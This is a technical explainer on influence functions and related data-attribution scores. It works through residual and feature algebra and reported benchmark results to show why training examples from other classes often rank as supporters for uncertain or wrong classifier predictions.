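# Example-based explanations of uncertain and wrong predictions: why the chosen training examples come from other classes

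## What is an example-based explanation, and when has it failed?

An example-based explanation is a short list of training examples offered as the reason for a single prediction by a machine-learning model. When an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", for instance, the explanation might be three cat pictures from the training set that supposedly led to that label. Developers use such lists to trace errors to bad data, and users can check a prediction against cases they understand. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares these explanations to the way people make decisions by recalling earlier cases.

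The usual methods score every training example, but nobody can read tens of thousands of them, so the system displays a short list of those with the highest scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, warn that the highest-scoring examples tend to include outliers that score highly for many different inputs, and examples that repeat one another. The lists are hardest to understand when the prediction is uncertain or wrong, because they may then contain pictures with another label, mislabeled pictures, or pictures that seem unrelated to the input.

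### The classifier and its loss

Suppose a classifier takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each of three classes, cat, dog and frog. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, and its probability is the model's confidence. For one photograph of a cat, the probabilities are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog, so the model predicts cat with a confidence of 0.6. The input whose prediction somebody wants explained, here the photograph, is called the test input, even if it doesn't come from a test set.

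Training reduces the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the recorded label less probability. The standard loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the label. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.51 under the label "cat" and 2.30 under "frog". The residual gives the error in each class's probability. It is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the label and zeros elsewhere, which is $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$ under "cat" and $(0.6, 0.3, -0.9)$ under "frog".

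A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Training moves the parameters in small steps against the gradients of the training examples. The length of an example's gradient, called its gradient norm, is large when the model gives the example's label a low probability. If somebody had labelled the cat photograph in the training set as a frog, it would be a mislabelled example, and its gradient norm would be large unless the model had memorised the wrong label. Mislabelled examples are one kind of class outlier. Class outliers are training examples with high loss because they are mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual for their class.

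### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question of explanation as a counterfactual: how would the loss on the test input change if one training example had not been there? Retraining the model once per training example would answer it, at a prohibitive cost. So they borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics, the influence function. It gives the training example $z$ a tiny amount of extra weight in the training loss, works out how far the best parameters would shift, and from that shift computes the change in the test loss. Removing an example from a training set of $n$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so a rescaling yields an estimate of what removal would do:

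$$\text{change in test loss on removing } z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The product is easiest to read from the right. The gradient of the loss on the training example, $\nabla L(z)$, is the push that this example exerts on the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the training set as a whole resists a move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions with less resistance. The test gradient, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test input.

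The result is an influence score, which estimates how much one training example moved the model towards or away from a given output on the test input. An example with a positive score is a supporter, since the test loss would be higher without it, and one with a negative score is an opposer. Some papers use the opposite sign. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus in front and, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes, measures the effect of adding weight to an example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps that version, in which a positive score means the example is harmful. A training example also has a score on itself, called its self-influence, and Koh and Liang ranked training e-mails by it to find wrong spam labels.

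The estimate can be very accurate. Koh and Liang tested it with logistic regression (a simple one-layer classifier) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They removed training examples, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. With a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86. But the derivation assumes that the parameters minimize a strictly convex loss, which is usually not true of neural networks. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the common workaround, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation and adds a damping term to make it invertible. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work has shown that such workarounds make the score a worse estimate of the effect of removing an example.

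### Other ways to score a training example

The gradient dot product, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$, leaves out the Hessian. It is positive when a training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on the test input. The gradient cosine, $\cos(\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}), \nabla L(z))$, divides the dot product by both gradient norms, so only the gradients' directions matter.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints, the copies of the parameters saved during training. The score of a training example $z$ for a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ is $\sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla L(w_i, z) \cdot \nabla L(w_i, z_{\text{test}})$, where $L$ is the loss, $\eta_i$ is the step size and $w_i$ is the parameters at checkpoint $i$. TracIn needs no Hessian and no assumption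 that training has converged, though using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced representer points. The method splits the model's raw score for a class into a sum with one term per training example, $\alpha_i\, f_i \cdot f_{\text{test}}$. Here $f_i$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ are the values in the network's last hidden layer for training example $i$ and the test example, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of training example $i$ for that class. Positive terms raise the class's score and negative terms lower it.

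In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of a training set. For each test input, they fitted a linear formula to the outcomes, $\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i \mathbf{1}_i$, where $\mathbf{1}_i$ is one if example $i$ was in the subset and zero if not. The weight $\theta_i$ is the example's score, and it describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not any single trained network. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the prediction wrong. This suggests that a list of three or five pictures can leave out many of the training images that influence a prediction.

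Feature similarity is the simplest score. It uses no losses or labels and ranks training examples by $\cos(f_{\text{test}}, f_i)$, which measures how similar the network's features are for the test input and the training example.

### Which label the method explains

Computing a loss requires a label, so every gradient score needs a label for the test input, but in ordinary use the true label is unknown. For this reason, Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, use the predicted class instead. Hanawa and colleagues make the same substitution in their definition of an explanation. A supporter is then an example that favours the predicted label, whether or not the prediction is right.

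Example-based methods differ in which label they explain, and the difference matters when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier calls a cat a dog. A method that explains "dog" should return dogs as supporters, while a method that explains "cat" should return cats as supporters and dogs among the opposers. Garima and colleagues show a misclassified automobile from CIFAR-10 whose TracIn supporters are automobiles of a similar type, which appears to explain the true label. They also point out that the representer method's positive and negative examples swap roles relative to TracIn's on misclassified inputs, because the representer method explains the prediction score and TracIn explains the loss. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues track the correct class's margin over its strongest rival, so they also need the true label. One should therefore check which label a method was explaining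 before calling a supporter's label wrong.

### Three complaints

People who call an example-based explanation bad may mean that the example's label differs from the predicted class (class mismatch), that the example does not resemble the test input (irrelevance), or that it did not affect the prediction (unfaithfulness). The earlier evaluations that Schoenegger and Roth review include a test for each problem: whether the labels agree, whether the model's internal representations of the two inputs are close, and whether training on the chosen examples alone reproduces the original output.

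Hanawa and colleagues reject examples whose class differs from the predicted one. They argue that a picture of a dog offered in support of "cat" looks illogical and may lead users to ignore an accurate model. But an example from another class can be a real cause of a prediction. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of a ready-made network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. For one fish image that the model classified correctly, some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Training only the top layer amounts to logistic regression, and for that kind of model their estimates of each training example's effect closely matched the results of retraining, so the dogs are hard to dismiss as noise. The formula behind those estimates favours the dogs because of the residuals, the gaps between predicted probabilities and true labels. An example from the same class can also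 hurt a prediction. In a model that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training 7 that lowered the predicted probability that a test 7 was a 7.

A training example can share the predicted label and still be irrelevant to the test input. For a model that sorts animals from vehicles, Hanawa and colleagues count a frog as a failed explanation for a cat, even though both are animals. In a worse case, described in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner gave the representer method four different test images with the same predicted class and got the same three training images each time, in the same order. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reports a similar problem with influence functions, whose top examples are often outliers or mislabelled. Such examples may well have shaped the model,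 but they affect its predictions in general and so tell a user little about a particular input.

A list of examples can also have the right labels and look convincing but be unfaithful to the model. Ranking training pictures by raw pixel similarity gives the same order for a trained network and one with random parameters, so the ranking can't explain what the trained network does. The problem is subtler in the representer method, which retunes the last layer with an added penalty so that it can write each prediction as a sum of contributions from training examples. Sui and colleagues found that the chosen examples changed with the strength of that penalty, which makes it unclear whether the list explains the original model or the retuned one.

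Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check, because researchers dispute the obvious test, leave-one-out retraining, which removes a single example and trains the model again. Garima and colleagues object that if a picture has near-copies in the training set, removing one of them changes almost nothing, although the copies together matter. Training also involves chance, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* concludes that agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not guarantee better retrieval of the relevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues instead trained language models with and without the sentences that carried a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked those sentences out. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

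### Four conditions

Explanations can go wrong in four circumstances, which often occur together, though each can occur without the others. Low confidence means the model assigns a low probability to the class it predicts. Misclassification means the predicted class is not the true one. Class overlap is a region of inputs where more than one class is likely, so no boundary can separate the classes without error. Wrong labels are errors in the classes recorded for training examples.

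The model correctly classified the cat photograph with a confidence of 0.6. The prediction would still be correct at 0.4, with 0.3 each for dog and frog. A model can be that unsure because its training data had few cats in that pose, even if every label is correct and the animals don't really resemble each other.

If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.95 for the same photograph, it would be making a confident error. A model can make errors even when the classes don't overlap and the training labels are correct. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions (2026)* describes a model that mistook a jay for a little blue heron, apparently because the jay stood in a wetland, like most of the herons in the training set. Koh and Liang deliberately produced errors in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital.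 The training data included 24 children, and they deleted 20 who had not been readmitted. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then got many children in the test set wrong. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, and the records of all four were accurate.

When classes overlap, by contrast, a model can make mistakes even though it has nothing to correct. If 70 per cent of the photographs too blurred to tell a cat from a dog show cats, the best possible classifier answers "cat" for them with confidence 0.7 and is wrong three times in ten, however carefully people label the data. Single pictures can be ambiguous too. One training image in Koh and Liang's experiments showed both a dog and a fish. Their model had 77 per cent confidence on that image, the lowest of any training image, and the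 next lowest was 90 per cent.

A model trained on some wrong labels can still get most predictions right. Garima and colleagues changed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training labels to the wrong class that the model scored highest. Accuracy on test images fell from 93.4 to 87.0 per cent. Accuracy on the training set was 99.6 per cent, so the network had apparently memorised most of the false labels. But wrong labels sometimes harm a prediction directly. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions (2026)*, the ten most harmful training examples for a misclassified handwritten digit all had flipped labels, compared with only three of the ten for a misclassified medical scan.

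Some cases are hard to categorize. Yeh and colleagues traced an antelope misclassified as a deer to training images that showed antelopes together with another animal and were labeled as the other animal. Whether those labels are wrong is debatable, because the other animal is in the picture and the dataset allows only one label per image.

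## How can an influence score favour a training example from another class?

A gradient score compares the test input with a training example on both the features that the network computes for them and their residuals. The residuals depend on the labels and on the model's probabilities. Two training pictures with identical features can therefore get very different scores, and a picture with another label can support a prediction.

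### Residuals times features

The last layer of a network shows this most simply. It takes an input's features $f$ and computes a raw score for each class, $z_c = w_c \cdot f$, where $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For the label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is then

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

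If the raw score of class $c$ rises a little, the second term rises at the rate $p_c$. If $c$ is the label, the first term also falls at a rate of one. So the loss changes at the rate $p_c - 1$ for the label and $p_c$ for every other class. These rates make up the residual, $r$.

Each weight multiplies one feature, so the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is $r_c f$. The dot product of the test input's gradient with the training example's gradient adds up one such term per class:

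$$\sum_c (r_{\text{test},c}\, f_{\text{test}}) \cdot (r_c\, f) \;=\; (r_{\text{test}} \cdot r)\,(f_{\text{test}} \cdot f)$$

The score is the residual product times the feature product. Hanawa and colleagues derive this for logistic regression, and Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues derive it for the last layer of a deep network in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023). The gradient cosine is likewise the cosine of the residuals times the cosine of the features.

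If the two examples have the same label, the residual product can't be negative, because both residuals are zero or negative at that label and zero or positive everywhere else. If the labels differ, the product can have either sign.

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each raw score. The gradient for the biases is the residual, so they contribute $r_{\text{test}} \cdot r$ to the influence score however little the two inputs resemble each other, and this contribution can be large. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) examined a small news classifier in which 102 of 21,222 parameters were biases, leaving aside its word embeddings. Added up over training, the gradients for those 102 biases were longer than the gradients for all the other weights, although the biases themselves hardly changed. The researchers then removed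 the top TracIn supporters of each test input and retrained. The output for the true class fell by 0.036 on average when the influence scores included the biases and by 0.065 when they excluded them, so excluding the biases identified examples that mattered more.

### The general form

A score that uses all of a network's layers has a similar structure. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of each class's raw score with respect to each parameter (the Jacobian). The gradient of the loss is $J^{\top} r$, and the dot product of two gradients is

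$$r_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, K\, r, \qquad K = J_{\text{test}}\, J^{\top}$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two inputs and has one row and one column per class. Each entry gives the change in one class's raw score at the test input when one class's raw score is pushed at the training example. For the last layer alone, $K$ is the feature product times the identity matrix, so lowering the "dog" score on the training picture changes only the "dog" score on the test picture. In the whole network, it may also change the "cat" score. Influence functions place the inverse Hessian between the two Jacobians, $K = J_{\text{test}} H^{-1} J^{\top}$, while TracIn sums the product of the Jacobians, without the Hessian, over checkpoints. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition to compare scoring methods.

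Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the residual as a force. A training step pulls the label's probability up and lowers those of the other classes, because the probabilities sum to one. The kernel determines how strongly that force affects predictions for other inputs. To demonstrate this, Ren trained a digit classifier for one large step on a picture of a 4. The probability of "4" rose for that picture. It also rose for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, and the model became less sure that the 9 was a 9. The prediction for a picture of a 0 barely changed.

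### A cat, a rival class and four training pictures

This example uses invented probabilities, not experimental results. A model gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for frog. It predicts "cat", so the residual under that label is $(-0.55, 0.40, 0.15)$. Four training pictures have features equally similar to the photograph's, so only their residuals can make their influence scores differ.

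| Training picture | Recorded label | Probabilities (cat, dog, frog) | Residual | Residual product | Residual cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | cat | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | −0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.0425 | 0.99 |
| Dog | frog | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.85, −0.90 | 0.1775 | 0.21 |
| Dog | cat | 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | −0.92, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.869 | 0.97 |
| Cat | dog | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90, −0.92, 0.02 | −0.860 | −0.96 |

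The typical cat has the lowest positive score, even though it is the picture most people would want to see as an explanation. Its residual points in almost exactly the right direction, raising "cat" and lowering "dog" and "frog", but the residual is tiny because the model already gives the picture's label a probability of 0.95.

The dog labelled "cat" scores about twenty times as much. The model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.08 for this picture, so training on the label strongly raises "cat" and lowers "dog". Both changes support the prediction for the test photograph, where "dog" is the main rival. The cat labelled "dog" has the opposite effects, which makes it a strong opposer.

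The surprising case is the dog labelled "frog", which supports "cat" more than four times as strongly as the typical cat does. Nothing about the picture or its label has to do with cats. The wrong label asks the model to raise "frog" and lower "dog", and lowering "dog" takes probability away from the strongest rival of "cat". The residual product adds up three effects:

$$(-0.55)(0.05) + (0.40)(0.85) + (0.15)(-0.90) = -0.0275 + 0.34 - 0.135 = 0.1775$$

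The first term is negative because the label also lowers "cat" slightly, and the last is negative because the label raises "frog", which also competes with "cat". But the model gives "frog" a probability of only 0.15 for the test photograph, so the gain from lowering "dog" outweighs both losses.

Suppose a small training step on this picture changes the photograph's raw scores by −0.005 for cat, −0.085 for dog and +0.09 for frog, which is a tenth of the residual with its sign reversed. The probability of cat rises from 0.450 to 0.457, while dog falls from 0.400 to 0.375 and frog rises from 0.150 to 0.168. This small step therefore helps the prediction. With a step ten times as large, frog gains so much that the probability of cat falls to 0.442. Gradient scores estimate the effect of a small change, and a large change can have the opposite effect.

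A training example doesn't need a wrong label to support "cat". If the second picture showed a real frog that the model took for a dog, its score would be the same, because its label and probabilities would be the same and the formula has no term for whether the label is true. Even an ordinary frog picture with probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95 has a residual product of 0.003 with the photograph, which makes it a supporter of "cat", although it would rarely reach the top of a list.

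The assumption of equal features favours the odd pictures, because a typical cat should resemble a cat photograph more than a dog does. But the difference would have to be large for the typical cat to rank first. It outscores the dog labelled "frog" only if the dog's feature product is less than about 24 per cent of its own. To outscore the dog labelled "cat", that figure must be less than about 5 per cent.

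Another assumption is that the model hasn't memorised the wrong labels. Memorising them would shrink their residuals and scores. Ren tracked memorisation using artificial data with three classes. When an example lay near the centre of one class but had the label of another, the model's prediction for it first moved towards its neighbours' class, because their combined effect was stronger than that of its own label. As the model learned to classify the neighbours correctly, their residuals shrank and the prediction moved towards the recorded label. A score that uses only the final parameters may therefore miss a mislabelled picture that had a large residual earlier in training. TracIn can still detect it if the selected checkpoints include that period.

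### What normalising changes

The gradient cosine removes the advantage of a long residual. In the example, the dog labelled "frog" has a residual about twenty times as long as the typical cat's. It scores higher only because of that length, since its direction fits the test photograph poorly. With cosines, the typical cat comes first at 0.99 and the dog labelled "frog" drops to 0.21. The dog is still a supporter, because dividing by a length can't change the score's sign, but cats with reasonably similar features now rank above it.

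The dog labelled "cat" loses little of its score, because its residual, though long, points in nearly the same direction as the test photograph's, giving a cosine of 0.97. A slightly higher feature cosine would put it ahead of the typical cat. Any check that compares recorded labels with the predicted class, such as the one that Hanawa and colleagues apply, would count this explanation as a success, even though a user would see a dog offered as a reason for "cat".

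Barshan and colleagues normalise influence functions in a related way. One of their scores divides the influence by the length of the parameter change that the training example causes. Since the length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, this gives the same ranking as the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change. That change includes the inverse Hessian, so the cosine no longer splits into a residual cosine and a feature cosine. Dividing by a length still can't change the sign of a score.

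### Explaining a raw score instead of the loss

The dog labelled "frog" supports "cat" only because the loss depends on the rival classes. The representer method explains one class's raw score. Yeh and colleagues point out in their comparison of methods that its formula has no residual for the test input. The formula multiplies the training example's residual at the explained class, with the sign reversed, by the feature product and a constant.

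For the raw score of "cat", and leaving out the constant, the dog labelled "cat" still comes first with 0.92, while the typical cat now gets 0.05 and the dog labelled "frog" gets −0.05. The frog label lowers the raw score of "cat" a little, and its effect of lowering "dog" doesn't count towards its score. In general, an example with another label can't support "cat" unless its feature product is negative, because its residual at "cat" is the probability of "cat", which can't be negative, and the method then changes the sign.

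Explaining the margin between cat and dog has the opposite effect. The margin is the raw score of "cat" minus that of "dog", so lowering the "dog" score increases it as much as raising the "cat" score. The dog labelled "frog" then gets an influence score of 0.80, ten times the typical cat's 0.08. This picture therefore supports the prediction if that means preferring "cat" to "dog", but counts against it if that means giving "cat" a high score.

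### Confidence and the split among rivals

It would be natural to blame low confidence for the strange supporters, since the model gave "cat" only 0.45. But confidence has no direct effect on the ranking. The test input's residual can be written as

$$r_{\text{test}} = (1 - p_{\text{cat}})\,(-1,\; s_{\text{dog}},\; s_{\text{frog}})$$

where $s_{\text{dog}}$ and $s_{\text{frog}}$ are the shares of the remaining probability that go to each rival. In the example, dog has $0.40/0.55$, or about 73 per cent, and frog has 27 per cent. The vector in brackets depends only on these shares. The factor in front is the same for every training example, so it multiplies all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The same is true of the general form, because $r_{\text{test}}$ enters it as a simple factor.

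If confidence rose to 0.90 with the same split between dog and frog, the four scores would shrink to 0.008, 0.032, 0.158 and −0.156. Each is 18 per cent of its former value, so the ranking is the same. The cosines would not change. These results assume that the features or the kernel stay fixed. In practice, confident and uncertain inputs usually have different features and different rivals, which may well make their lists differ.

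The scaling does affect comparisons of scores between test inputs. An uncertain prediction has larger scores throughout, so a fixed cut-off will return more examples for it than for a confident one. Its scores will also dominate an average over many test inputs. Neither result means the uncertain prediction depends on its training examples in a different way.

By contrast, changing how probability is split among the rival classes can change the list completely. If the test photograph had probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.40 for frog, the dog labelled "frog" would have a residual product of −0.26. Its label would raise the probability of frog, now the strongest rival, so the picture would become an opposer even though the model's confidence had not changed.

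A general condition follows from the same algebra. Let a training example have the label $k$, which is not the predicted class, and let $a_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$ for that example. With a positive feature product, it supports the prediction when

$$\sum_{j \neq \text{pred}} s_j\, a_j \;-\; a_{\text{pred}} \;>\; s_k$$

The left side is high when the model gives the training example a high probability of belonging to one of the test input's strong rivals. The right side is low when the example's own label is a weak rival. The dog labelled "frog" meets the condition because the model classifies it as the strong rival and its label is the weak one.

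This means an example labelled with the strongest rival class can't support the prediction through its residual, because a weighted average of the rivals' shares can't exceed the largest share. So in the last-layer score with positive feature products, a picture labelled "dog" can't support a "cat" prediction when dog is the runner-up. And if the rivals split the remaining probability evenly, no example with another label can support the prediction.

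Nguyen and colleagues analyse this even case. They assume that the model gives both examples' labels the same high probability, $\alpha$, and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. With $d$ classes, the residual product is then

$$-\frac{d\,(1-\alpha)^2}{(d-1)^2}$$

for two different labels. They conclude that, as the model becomes more confident, examples from different classes become unrelated and their gradients almost perpendicular. The product does shrink, but so does the product for two examples with the same label, and at the same rate. Their formulas make the same-label product exactly $d-1$ times as large at every level of confidence, which is nine times for ten classes. The residual cosine for different labels stays at $-1/(d-1)$. Growing confidence makes both gradients shorter, but it doesn't turn them away from each other.

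Their experiment with a small three-class network fits the worked example better. Mislabelled points had large gradients that pointed away from those of correctly labelled points in their true class, but not necessarily away from those of other classes. Likewise, a dog labelled "frog" should count strongly against predictions of "dog", while its effect on predictions of "cat" depends on which competing class scores highest.

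### Two classes

With only two classes there is only one rival, so it always has the whole of the remaining probability. If $a$ is the probability that the model gives to the training example's own label, and $p$ is its confidence on the test input, the residual product is

$$\pm\, 2\,(1-p)(1-a)$$

The sign is positive if the training label matches the predicted class and negative if it doesn't. Explaining the other class instead would flip every sign. With only two classes, there is no third label that could lower the other class's score without also lowering the predicted class's score. A training example with the other label can therefore support the prediction only if the feature or kernel product is negative.

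Many networks can't produce a negative feature product in the last layer. They use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the dot product of two vectors without negative entries can't be negative. If the last layer of a two-class model receives non-negative features, last-layer dot products and cosines never give class mismatch.

The inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of the dot product between two inputs. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together in the training set. The test input has the features $(1, 0.2)$ and a training example has $(0.2, 1)$, so their dot product is 0.4. An inverse Hessian with ones on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere turns the product into −0.43. It does so because it gives more weight to the difference between the two features, which has opposite signs in the two inputs. The training example therefore raises the loss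 on the test input if they have the same label and lowers it if their labels differ.

Koh and Liang observed the first of these effects in a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 7 appeared to help the prediction for a test 7, and every training 1 appeared to hurt it. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s scored as harmful. For logistic regression, the full formula agrees closely with retraining, so training on those 7s probably did make the prediction worse.

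Residuals alone therefore can't explain why dog pictures helped Koh and Liang's network to recognise a fish. The residuals affect the size of the dogs' influence scores, but in a two-class model the positive sign has to come from the kernel product. Koh and Liang also explained the same fish with a support vector machine, whose measure of similarity falls with pixel distance and is never negative. Nearby fish were mostly helpful to that model and dogs mostly harmful, whereas in the neural network pictures of either animal could help or hurt.

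Text classifiers show the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues computed gradient dot products between correctly labelled IMDB film reviews, which are classed as either positive or negative. Scores were almost always positive between reviews of the same class, but between reviews of different classes they clustered tightly around zero and were positive about as often as negative. The researchers attribute the uncertain sign to both the residuals and the features. With two classes, however, different labels always make the residual product negative, so about half of the feature products must also have been negative. The tight cluster around zero also suggests that few reviews from the other class would rank among the highest-scoring examples.

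### Ranking by absolute value

Some lists rank training examples by the size of the score and ignore its sign. Barshan and colleagues describe this as one form of explanation, and it is useful for finding the examples that affect a prediction most in either direction. Other classes appear in these lists for a simpler reason: examples that strongly oppose a prediction usually have another label. In the worked example, the dog labelled "cat" would come first with 0.869 and the cat labelled "dog" second with 0.860, far ahead of the other two. Two of the top three pictures would then have a label other than "cat". The dog labelled "frog" supports the prediction by weakening its rival, while the cat labelled "dog" works against it. Without the signs, a user might take the cat labelled "dog" as a reason for the prediction, although its score implies that removing it would make the model more confident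 in "cat".

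## How often do the chosen examples belong to another class, and does rescaling the scores help?

The formulas allow a picture of a dog to support the prediction "cat", but this matters in practice only if such pictures often rank first. Hanawa and colleagues found that the top training example had a label other than the predicted class more than 60% of the time with influence functions, but only about 0.4% of the time with the gradient cosine. Rescaling can therefore remove nearly all class mismatch, although a matching label doesn't make an example relevant or faithful.

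### Two tests of agreement

The identical class test uses only the highest-scoring training example. A method passes on a test input if that example's label matches the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right. The success rate is the share of test inputs on which the method passes.

The identical subclass test is stricter. The researchers randomly grouped a dataset's classes into two new ones, A and B, and trained a model to tell A from B. If A contains cats, ships and frogs, the top example for a cat should be a cat, and a ship counts as a failure even though it is also in A. The test uses only correct predictions, because if the model puts a cat in B, no example from B can be a cat.

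The experiments used two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (TREC, made up of questions, and AGNews, made up of news items) and two datasets of numerical measurements (Vehicle and Segment). For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression model and at least one neural network on part of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They then drew 500 test inputs and scored every training example the model had seen. They repeated this process ten times and averaged the success rates.

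| Score | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Last-layer feature dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Last-layer feature cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The Fisher kernel is an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over the possible labels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Relative influence is a normalised influence function. The Fisher kernel does little better than chance on the class test, where picking training examples at random would score about 0.17 if all classes were equally common.

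### A few examples with very large gradients

Hanawa and colleagues trace the poor results to the length of the vectors that the scores compare. The gradient dot product, the influence function and the Fisher kernel all have the form $\phi(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \phi(z)$. For the gradient dot product, $\phi(z)$ is the gradient. For the influence function, it is the gradient multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$, and for the Fisher kernel, it is the gradient multiplied by the same power of the Fisher matrix.

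A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, and the test vector's length doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose $z_i$ is an example that a user would find sensible and $z_j$ is one that a user would not. Since no cosine exceeds 1, $z_j$ is certain to outrank $z_i$ whenever

$$\|\phi(z_i)\| \;<\; \|\phi(z_j)\|\,\cos\!\big(\phi(z_{\text{test}}),\, \phi(z_j)\big)$$

If the vector for $z_j$ is twenty times as long as the vector for $z_i$, a cosine just above 0.05 is enough for $z_j$ to score higher, even when $z_i$ points in exactly the right direction. In a model with thousands of parameters, two vectors with a cosine of 0.05 are almost perpendicular and have almost nothing in common.

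The researchers plotted the vector lengths for all the training images of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for the images that came first in the class test. Very long vectors were rare in the training set, but the three dot-product scores ranked only images with very long vectors first. The same few images kept appearing for different test inputs, whatever the class. The gradient cosine did not favor images with very long vectors.

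The success rates fit this account. If the same training image ranked first for every test input, its label would match the predicted class about one time in ten on a dataset with ten equally common classes. Influence functions had a success rate of 0.10 for the small network on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for the one on MNIST.

In one AGNews case, influence functions chose the same top example for two headlines, a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka. The network had correctly classified the first headline, about John Kerry widening his lead in a California poll, as world news, and had wrongly classified the second, about IBM hiring more workers, as business. The gradient cosine chose a story about an election poll for the first headline and one about IBM's third quarter for the second.

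Long vectors distort even scores that contain no label or loss. For the CIFAR-10 network, the dot product of last-layer features scored 0.20 on the class test, while their cosine scored 0.78. An image that strongly activates the network's features can therefore dominate the lists even if it is correctly labelled.

### Accurate models had more mismatches

The averages conceal large differences between models. Here are six of the thirteen, with each model's accuracy on test inputs and its success rates on the class test:

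| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Influence function | Relative influence | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Segment, small network | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| TREC, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AGNews, small network | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
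| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient dot product tended to give less confusing explanations for less accurate classifiers, the reverse of what one might expect. It scored at least 0.71 on all seven models with an accuracy of 0.81 or less, but 0.55 or less on five of the six more accurate models.

This is probably because an accurate model gives most training labels a probability close to one, so most gradients are tiny and the few large ones stand out. A weak model has sizeable gradients on almost every example, so none stands out. Because this comparison is between whole models, it doesn't show whether one model's uncertain predictions get worse lists than its confident ones.

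### Limiting an example's effect on the whole model

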